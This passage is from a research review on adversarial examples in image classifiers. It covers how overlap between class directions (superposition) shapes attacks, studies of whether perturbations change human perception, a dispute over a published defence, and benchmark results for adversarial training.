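The second class has the most evidence both before and after the attack, but the network's answer changes from the second class to the first. The third class's direction overlaps positively with the first and negatively with the second, so evidence for the third class raises the first class's score and lowers the second's. If the third class's direction were (1, 1)/√2, the same evidence would raise both scores equally and could not change their order. Both arrangements put three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone does not determine which attacks work.

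The best attack follows from the weights. Let w_s and w_t be the rows of W_d that compute the scores of the true class and the target class. A perturbation δ moves the bottleneck by Wₑδ, which changes the gap between the two scores by (w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ. This equals the dot product of δ with the fixed vector Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). For a perturbation of length ε, the dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way:

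δ = ε · Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s) / ‖Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)‖

In the trained networks, the direction that carries a class's evidence into the bottleneck nearly matches the direction that reads it out. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for any class i in proportion to wᵢ · (w_t − w_s), where wᵢ is the direction for class i, s is the true class and t is the target. The attack changes only the evidence for s and t if these directions are perpendicular, but also changes the evidence for other classes when they overlap.

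Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Classes | Bottleneck dimensions | Similarity of PGD attacks to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

Random directions scored 0.00. Adding a nonlinear step to the output barely changed the figures, and a search that only estimates gradients from the network's outputs still scored 0.86 and 0.79 in the two larger settings.

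The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score gap. A gradient search should therefore find it whether or not any directions overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the weakness. Establishing that requires experiments that change the overlap.

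### Changing the compression and the arrangement

When the bottleneck has as many dimensions as there are classes, the networks learn perpendicular directions. Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in these networks in 1,000 attempts, at any budget they tried. With perpendicular directions, evidence for one class affects only that class's score. The target class can therefore overtake the original class only when its total becomes larger, which also changes the true class. Without recomputing the totals, one might have counted such cases as successful attacks.

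They also varied the number of classes and the width separately. With a budget of 0.2, networks with eight classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while networks with ten classes in five dimensions reached 87.2%. The similar number of classes cannot explain this difference. Width also helped when the number of classes per dimension was fixed. With four classes per dimension, robust accuracy was 11.1% in two dimensions and 33.5% in five.

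Another experiment kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class. This result is good support for the idea that attacks affect unrelated classes through overlap between class directions.

Shi and colleagues caution that the control without compression changes the network's width relative to the number of classes as well as the overlap. A layer can't hold more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so removing all the overlap means changing something else too. Comparing networks with the same width and accuracy but different amounts of harmful overlap would better isolate the effect of overlap.

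The same task may explain why attacks transfer. The best attack depends only on the dot products between directions, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change these. So two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks, even if none of their weights match.

How similarly separate training runs arrange their features depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, attacks built on one network fooled another 5% of the time. When the evidence for pairs of classes tended to appear together, the rate was 33%. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, it was 98%. Features that often occur together interfere most if their directions overlap, so training tends to keep them apart. Enough of these constraints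 leave only one arrangement. With six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between the arrangements of separate networks rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the three kinds of data.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Photographs have no totals to recompute, so for them Stevinson and colleagues asked only whether overlap between class directions predicts the pattern of an attack. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and inserted a bottleneck of 2 to 10 numbers just before the ten CIFAR-10 class scores.

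For each successful attack, they computed two lists. The first measures how far the perturbation pushes the image towards each class, using the gradient of that class's score with respect to the pixels. The second gives wᵢ · (w_t − w_s) for each class, which depends only on the final weights. They then computed the correlation between the two lists, leaving out the true class and the target because these would have made the lists agree automatically. For example, in one attack that changed the classification from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the weights.

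| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack (ε = 2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation is high where features overlap a lot and nearly disappears where they overlap little. The narrowest network's poor accuracy does not explain this, since a ResNet-50 with the same bottlenecks kept a clean accuracy of at least 94.5% and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because with two dimensions all ten scores depend on just two numbers, and any change to them shifts the scores in a pattern that the weights largely fix.

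The last column of the table is the hardest to reconcile with superposition as a general explanation. Widening the bottleneck cut the overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack barely changed. As a share of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, it fell from about 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerability is not merely an effect of reduced capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with the wider bottleneck, from 50.2% to 77.2%. That seems right, but the column also suggests that overlap in the last layer affects which other classes an attack disturbs much more than it affects whether the attack succeeds. Features in earlier layers may also overlap, and this experiment did not change those.

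Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also cause such overlap. In transformers without an added bottleneck, it reduced the number of dimensions that the final representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, but that it has not been shown to be necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so overlap may be the main source of vulnerability in networks with few dimensions for their features and matter little in others.

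### Which way does the causation run?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They tested both directions of causation, but only in small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions.

One set of experiments varied superposition and measured robustness. It used 30 networks trained on data of varying sparsity, since networks pack in more features when each feature is active less often. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks computed from the weights. Under a gradient attack, vulnerability showed one clear dip, where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Activating one member of a pair pushes the other's readout below zero, and the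 output step sets negative readouts to zero, so this kind of overlap does little harm.

The reverse experiments changed robustness and measured superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in ordinary networks as in robust ones. The robust networks were often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would predict, another sign that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

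Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in a real image network, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They took versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of adversarial training on ImageNet. For each one, they trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. With the number of active features held fixed, the activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which they interpret as less superposition. They write that they know of no other change that could explain this, but adversarial training may also make the activations less varied, and less varied activations are easier to rebuild however the features are arranged.

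They also found that, in the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, while PGD attacks activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by slightly changing many overlapping features at once. But a one-step gradient attack activated only 128, so an attack does not always need to activate so many features.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that do not fit the simple story. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" with the formula

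F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation. Four features with equal shares count as 4, while one feature with 97% and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

If overlap causes fragility, adversarial training should lower the number of effective features everywhere. The number did fall in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% for ten classes. But with two classes it could double, and in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping features when they don't.

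These results count against the claim that more features always mean more fragility. They are weaker evidence about interference itself, because F depends on how activation is shared among features, not on the angles between their directions. A network could hold more features in a less harmful arrangement, like the opposite pairs in the small networks. Both image studies also depend on autoencoders, which may split one feature into several or produce features that the network does not use.

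### Robust training drops the features that an attack can erase

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces overlap because it makes the network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

To test this, Elimadi fixed in advance which features were robust, multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Small networks with 20 dimensions then learned to reconstruct all 100 values. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. At the two highest levels, the network with ordinary training dropped none.

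The clean result depends largely on the set-up. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 5.7, so a typical input has a length of about 10. The attack can change the input by a tenth of that length, about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore swamp any weak feature, and a network trained against it gains little by storing such features. The networks also reconstruct their input instead of predicting a label, so "non-robust" here means weak, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use the term for features that are predictive but fragile. The experiment does establish a possible link between the two accounts, because fragile features in the data take up room in the network and so may add to the overlap among all the others.

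### Fragile parts of meaningful patterns

Elimadi's weak features are independent of the strong ones, but in photographs, fragile features may be pieces of meaningful ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* in 2021, before the work on superposition. They distinguished robust patterns, such as the shape of a whole dog, from non-robust features, which can be either small fragments of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, or artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with dogs.

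In their strictest test, a network trained on a fixed-target set, where robust features mislead, classified robustified test images. If its fragile features were all artefacts, it should have scored below chance. It scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11.1%, and between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% chance level. Fragments of meaningful patterns therefore seem to account for some of the fragile evidence, more clearly in the larger ImageNet photographs.

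*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* calls non-robust features "entangled" with robust ones. This entanglement is in the images. For example, a nose-like texture is weak but real evidence of a dog, because a nose is part of a dog. Superposition instead entangles features inside the network, so a feature can raise the score for "dog" without being evidence of a dog.

### The right variables, moved by irrelevant changes

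The networks in the evidence-counting task represent the right macro-variables. They have a direction for each class and are right more than 95% of the time. Raising a class's evidence raises its score, as the correct coarse model predicts. The fault appears only when an experimenter changes something that should make no difference, such as the third class's 0.1 in the earlier example, and measures the scores of the other two classes.

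Overlap also makes it harder to intervene on individual features inside a network. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) reports that in language models, intervening on one feature inevitably affects others whose directions are not perpendicular to it. Reducing this interference made targeted interventions more reliable. It is not yet known whether it would also make the models harder to attack.

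On the data-based account, a perturbation works because it adds evidence that predicts the target class in ordinary photographs. On the superposition account, much of what it adds does not predict the target class and affects the output only because of how features overlap in that particular network. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that determine the output.

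The relabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues do not fully settle the matter. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from these perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of individually useful features. The formula for the best attack supports a modest version of this explanation. Even when features overlap heavily, the attack raises some of the target's own evidence, and a new network could learn from that evidence.

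Changing the overlap while keeping the data fixed would be a more decisive test. In the evidence-counting task, a wide enough network has no adversarial examples, but in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier, however wide, is both highly accurate and robust, because the fragile evidence is in the data. For photographs, the only comparable experiment widened the bottleneck, which barely changed accuracy under attack. This result favours the data-based account, or at least some cause other than overlap in the last layer.

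Transfer between networks could provide another test. Attacks that carry evidence from the data should fool any network that uses the same evidence, however it arranges its features, while attacks that depend on overlap should fail between networks with different arrangements, as 95% of them did when the inputs were independent. Ordinary training on photographs rarely produces different arrangements, because separate runs on CIFAR-10 end up with similar ones. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, the order of the class directions differed at random from run to run. Testing attacks between such networks would be informative if each network were pre-trained separately, since shared starting weights would make transfer likely under either explanation.

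## Experiments on people: does the human-level variable really stay the same?

Attacks designed to fool one network often fool others, and some might fool people too. If an altered photograph of a cat looked like a dog to both people and the network, the network's new answer would be correct. Most papers on attacks assume without checking that this does not happen.

The result of a check depends on the question people are asked. The human-level variable is the label that most people give to a single image when they have time to look and the right answer is among the options. A perturbation can leave that label unchanged but still change people's answers to other questions, such as whether an aeroplane looks more like a cat or a dog, or whether somebody has edited the photograph.

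### Labels given at a glance

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of flashing noise. Participants pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes at this speed even on clean pictures, so a weak influence can show up as a change in the error rate. Brief viewing also leaves the brain little time for feedback between stages of vision, and the attacked networks had no such feedback.

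Elsayed and colleagues designed an attack that had to fool ten networks at once. Each network received the image through an added layer that imitated the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, four times the common limit, and the changes were visible. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the image. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

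Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points. For cats and dogs, only 22 of the 35 participants did worse with the upright version.

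In another condition, neither of the available labels was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a budget of 40/255, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the target label more than half the time in all three pairs of categories. A perturbation that only degraded the image would not favour one wrong label over the other, so it must have contained something that looked dog-like to people. But participants could not answer "aeroplane", so the image may still have looked like an aeroplane to them throughout.

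Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the clean image. If they used people's answers to the altered image instead, people could never be fooled. They say the perturbations generally don't change the label for someone with unlimited time, and invite readers to confirm this by looking at the pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this claim with 50 people and the cat and dog pictures. People usually still chose the original label, but their error rate was higher with upright perturbations (13.5%) than with flipped ones (8.9%). One possible reason is that the upright perturbations covered up details that distinguish cats from dogs, which would be an ordinary loss of information rather than an illusion.

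### Comparing two versions without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side. For example, both might show the same omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks participants had to pick the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. The pictures differed only in their perturbations, so only these could lead people to favour one.

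Averaged over the four budgets, people picked the version predicted by the networks' answers about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's answers for the same pair of pictures changed with the question, so they were not just choosing the more distorted one. The bias was about as large in another experiment, where one picture had a perturbation towards the target and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. When both pictures showed a real cat, one altered to make the networks more likely to classify it as a cat and the other less likely, the bias was about 4 percentage points.

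Even a budget of 2/255 had a reliable but very small effect. In the omelette type of experiment, people's choices matched the prediction 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations matched it 85.3% of the time. The network's response was about 18 times as large as the human one, measured as the difference from the 50% expected from guessing.

In a separate test, people labelled single altered images and made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. The human-level variable therefore stayed the same while a different human response changed. In Chalupka and colleagues' terms, the two omelettes are in the same cell if the behaviour is naming the object, but in different cells if it is judging which picture looks more like a cat.

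The result also supports the idea that perturbations contain real evidence about the target class. Convolutional networks and transformers, which process images quite differently, both produced perturbations that biased people in the predicted direction. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. When participants had to choose between a perturbation from each type of network, they clearly preferred the transformer's, which tended to follow the edges of objects. People can apparently detect some of the evidence that networks use, but it barely affects their judgment when the object is plain to see.

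### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess which label a network had given to a picture. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants in total. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. Given the network's label and one random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. In another experiment, participants saw 100 handwritten digits that an attacker had altered by changing up to 14% of the pixels, and had to guess the wrong label the network had given each one. Zhou and Firestone report that 89% of participants did better than chance.

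That last figure is a poor measure of how often participants agreed with the network. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that participants had picked the network's digit 16% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The measure was more misleading in the experiments with 48 images and 48 possible labels. Participants who agreed with the network on two images counted as better than chance, and so did half of those who agreed on one. By this count, 45% of people guessing at random would have been classed as agreeing with the network. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half the images.

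Dujmović and colleagues also showed that people's agreement with the network depends on which other labels they are offered. For each of ten fooling images, participants chose between the network's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, they chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. The researchers then picked alternatives that shared an obvious feature of the picture. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In the first test, participants had mostly been ruling out labels that clearly did not fit.

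Neither side of this debate shows that an attack changes what people see. Fooling images have no human label for an attack to change. The altered digits have one, but the task did not let people choose it. Zhou and Firestone distinguished between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing, as a cloud can look like a dog without anybody taking it for one. The human-level variable is what the picture looks to be. They also doubted that people could decipher attacks that make thousands of tiny changes across a whole photograph. The 52% result of Veerabadran and colleagues suggests that even these photographs can slightly resemble the attack's target, though far too weakly for anyone to name it.

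### Small changes that do move people's labels

All these perturbations came from networks with little resistance to attack. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared them with perturbations from adversarially trained networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each, without flashing noise afterwards. The participants chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The original category was always among the options, so this test comes much closer to measuring the label than a choice between two wrong answers.

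The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of up to 30. Each photograph contained 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so a length of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 per value. Two unrelated photographs from the same collection are about 130 apart. Random noise of length 30 does not stop people from recognising the object.

| Source of the perturbation, at length 30 | Effect on people's answers |
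|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Hardly any change of category |
| Robust network, attacking the original category | About 90% of answers no longer the original category |
| Robust network, aiming at a chosen category | About 60% of answers the chosen category (guessing gives 11%) |
| Blend with a photograph of the chosen category | No increase in answers for the chosen category |

The first row is the best direct support for the usual assumption that adversarial perturbations leave the human-level variable unchanged. Perturbations that easily fool an ordinary network left people's labels almost unchanged, even at a length far above the usual limits. The next two rows show that the assumption fails for other perturbations of exactly the same length, so whether it holds depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

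The 90% probably includes some guesses about pictures that no longer looked like anything, because participants had to pick one of the nine animals. Guessing cannot explain the 60%, since guesses would have been spread over the other categories. The brief viewing time does not seem to explain the results either, because in follow-up experiments, times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the original category was lost. The targeted changes also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where 55% of answers matched the target category.

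A perturbation typically had to be about twice as strong to have the same effect on people as on a second robust network. A robust network may therefore change its answer from "dog" to "cat" at a strength where people still see a dog, which makes the picture an adversarial example. If the perturbation grows further in the same direction, people start to see a cat too, and the network's answer becomes correct.

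### What this means for training on a fixed budget

The handwritten 3 that Tramèr and colleagues turned into a 5 was an invariance error, because its label changed for people but not for the models. The pictures Gaziv and colleagues made were not invariance errors for the robust network used to design them, because its answer changed too. They would be invariance errors for a network whose answer stayed the same throughout a ball of radius 30 around the original image.

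Suppose someone trained such a network and tested it on the pictures made to remove the original category. It would keep the original label every time. The usual formula compares the network's answer with the label of the clean photograph, so it would give a robust accuracy of 100%. But people gave the original label only about 10% of the time, so the network would disagree with about 90% of their answers.

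A radius of 30 is much larger than common budgets. Gaziv and colleagues trained their most effective network with a budget of 3, and their results give no sign that people's labels change at that length. The limit of 8/255 is harder to judge. In photographs of this size, a perturbation that uses the whole limit has an ℓ2 length of about 12. With the best robust network, people already named the chosen category more than 10% of the time at a length of 9.

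These lengths are not directly comparable, though, because an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can concentrate the change in the few places that matter most, such as an animal's face. Gaziv and colleagues also made some ℓ∞ versions and judged by eye that the effects were similar, but they measured people's responses mainly with ℓ2 budgets. A limit of 8/255 probably allows some pictures that people would relabel, especially when the original photograph was already borderline, but how many is unknown.

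### Noticing the change

Papers often call adversarial changes "imperceptible", and newer studies have tested whether people can see them. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each participant judged 50 images, which were ten photographs shown in their original form and with attacks of size 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255.

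Detection was easier than it would be in ordinary life because participants knew that many of the images had been altered and had seen an example of a strong perturbation beforehand. Even so, perturbations at the standard budget for testing robustness are clearly not invisible. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful.

Requiring that people not notice the change is reasonable for an attacker who has to get past a human guard. It is not a reasonable standard for deciding whether the network made a mistake, because people can notice a change and still give the old label. People in the survey were never asked to name the bird, so the detection rates cannot show whether any labels changed.

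A low detection rate is somewhat more informative. If people cannot find an alteration when they are looking for it, it is unlikely to have changed which animal the picture shows, except perhaps in a borderline case.

Some attacks don't limit how much the pixels can change. They recolour parts of the photograph or regenerate it with a diffusion model, and their inventors rely on the result looking natural. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran six of these attacks against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested the altered photographs on 346 people. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

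| Attack | Method | Average rating of real photographs | Average rating of altered ones | Success against the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 8.1% |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 14.2% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 42.8% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 45.2% |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 92.2% |

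A small study can miss a real difference between two sets of ratings, so finding no difference does not prove that they are the same. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the two averages lie within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six attacks passed. The smallest gap was 1.1 points, for AdvPP, which rarely fooled the network.

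Fazlija and colleagues count an attack of this kind as successful if people give the altered image its old label, the network gets it wrong, and people don't rate it as noticeably more modified than a real photograph. The ratings test only the last condition. This hardly matters for the colour attacks, because people would still label a lizard with red patches as a lizard. But ACA in effect produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. People might label some of them differently, and without a limit on pixel changes there is not even a rough reason to assume they wouldn't. For such attacks, researchers need to collect new labels as well as ratings of realism.

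### Pictures on which people disagree

All these tests compare an altered image with a label that people are supposed to share. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied images that people label differently. They used a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits that lay on the boundary between two of a network's answers, or that two networks classified differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7. People chose a digit from 0 to 9 for each image they saw. After exclusions, the data contained 116,715 answers from 246 people, covering 19,943 images.

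People disagreed about more than half of the images. For most images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two digits the researchers had aimed for. So the boundaries between a network's answers are at least sometimes near images that people are also unsure about. This is only limited evidence that networks and people agree, because the diffusion model kept the images close to real handwriting, and a shape halfway between a 3 and a 7 is likely to confuse anybody. Before one network was trained further on people's answers, its uncertainty about an image had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed (0.08). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.74.

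The small number of answers per image, about six on average, also limits the results. Wei and colleagues counted an image as dividing opinion even if only one person read a 7 and the other five read a 3. Some of those lone answers may have been slips. But some of the differences between people were consistent, because training a network on one person's answers improved its predictions of that person's other answers by about 5 percentage points, compared with training on the whole group.

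These images show that the cells into which people sort pictures have blurred edges, and that the edges lie in slightly different places for different people. They do not show that ordinary attacks change human labels, because they are generated from scratch rather than made by slightly altering photographs. The blurring makes no difference for a clear photograph of a cat. But if a picture lies near the edge of a cell, a tiny perturbation could change the majority label, and it would be arbitrary to call the network wrong for changing its answer as well.

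### A disputed claim about attacks at 8/255

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". The defended network receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of many of its internal layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. An earlier version of their report put its robust accuracy near zero, but Fort found a bug that let the attack exceed the common budget of 8/255. Each round of the search started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. The attackers acknowledged the bug and fixed it. Within the 8/255 budget, their attacks lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on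 CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, argues that when attacks within the limit fool a strong version of the defence, they often also change what people see, so researchers should not count all of them as failures. Fort had shown a lecture audience two attacked images, with a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the network did.

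This evidence is weak, and it comes from one of the defence's inventors, who benefits if the successful attacks don't count. Two images chosen for a lecture cannot show how common the effect is. The note also includes no answers for the original images, which matters because CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. A short list of classes can also push people towards a label they would never have given without it, as happened with the volcano and the table lamp.

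The idea is plausible, since Gaziv and colleagues found that some networks do produce small changes that make people see a different animal. Zhang and colleagues, on the opposite side of the dispute, also report that some of their perturbations visibly resemble the target, such as one that turned "cat" into "dog", though others had no visible meaning. But a recognisable pattern in a magnified perturbation does not mean that people would relabel the picture. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a network can produce meaningful-looking perturbations and still have very little robustness.

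Zhang and colleagues tested a defended network on 100 images from CIFAR-100. It classified about 64 correctly without an attack and about 14 under the strongest one, a loss of about 50. To restore the original figure of 48%, people would have to agree with the network's new label on about 34 of those 50 images, and nobody has tested whether they do. A proper test would show people the attacked images mixed with originals and images with flipped perturbations, offer the original label among the options, and count an error only where people chose that label. Without such a test, 14% is a better estimate than 48% for this network, though it may be slightly too low.

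## Training image models to ignore such changes, and how far it works

If a network fails because its answer depends on pixel details that make no difference to people, training it to give the same answer for all images in the same human cell should fix the problem. Nobody can list every image in a human cell, so every training method needs a substitute, such as people's answers to altered images, the set of images within a small distance of each photograph, or an assumption about which features cause the label.

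### Asking people after each change

Chalupka and colleagues collected new answers for altered images. Their training loop works as follows:

1. Train a network C to predict the behaviour from the image.
2. Pick some images at random and, for each one, a target value of the behaviour that differs from its present value.
3. Search for the altered image j that minimises (1 − α) · |C(j) − target| + α · d(j, original), where d is the distance between two images and α sets how much closeness counts.
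4. Show the altered images to the true source of the behaviour and record its responses.
5. Add the altered images and the true responses to the training set, then start again.

The search approximates the smallest change that moves the network's prediction to the target. If the behaviour itself doesn't change, the altered image is an adversarial example, and it enters the next round of training with its correct label.

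On the images of bars, the share of manipulations that failed to change the behaviour fell from almost 40% in the first round to about 6% after 20 rounds. By then the network had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar, which affects the behaviour, and not to change the vertical bar, which predicts the behaviour but doesn't affect it. The manipulations also altered fewer irrelevant pixels.

For handwritten digits, paid annotators supplied the true labels. Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, each to tell one digit from all the others. In every round, each network altered 1,000 images, and 200 annotators labelled the 10,000 results by typing a digit or a question mark, with five annotators for each image. Over the rounds, the alterations failed less often and grew larger on average. A real change of digit requires removing and adding whole strokes, and the later alterations increasingly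 did this.

These results support the diagnosis, because correcting the network's answers inside the cells made the input changes that flip its answer match those that flip the true answer. But the tasks were simple, and the experiments did not measure accuracy against adversarial changes up to a fixed size. A search that stops at a local minimum may also miss smaller changes that would fool the network.

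### The most robust networks

Adversarial training needs no annotators because it assumes that every image within a small distance of a training image has the same label. This makes it practical for very large training sets, but it mislabels any image whose class has really changed.

An April 2026 version of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table shows the progress since 2017. At a budget of 8/255, a network with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0% under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 44.04% correctly under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. Its network was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, most of them generated by a diffusion model. With five annotators per altered image, the loop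 of Chalupka and colleagues would have needed 2.5 billion answers to go through that many images once.

One entry in the table scores higher under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. It adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. This gave 75.28%, which Bunzel lists as the best score. An attack that approximates the gradient through the added operation then lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

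The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison also uses MeanSparse, and its score of 62.12% was measured only with AutoAttack. Stronger attacks lowered the scores of MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by two to three percentage points, so the ImageNet score may also be somewhat too high.

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Most robust network, clean images | Same network under attack | Best ordinary network, clean images |
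|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-100 figures for the robust network come from RobustBench, and those for ordinary networks come from Bunzel. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The records may therefore still stand only because few people have submitted new models.

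### The cost in clean accuracy

The gap between the first and last columns exaggerates how much clean accuracy networks lose by being robust, because the best ordinary networks often have a different design and sometimes more training data. Bunzel also compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, while the other two hardly change.

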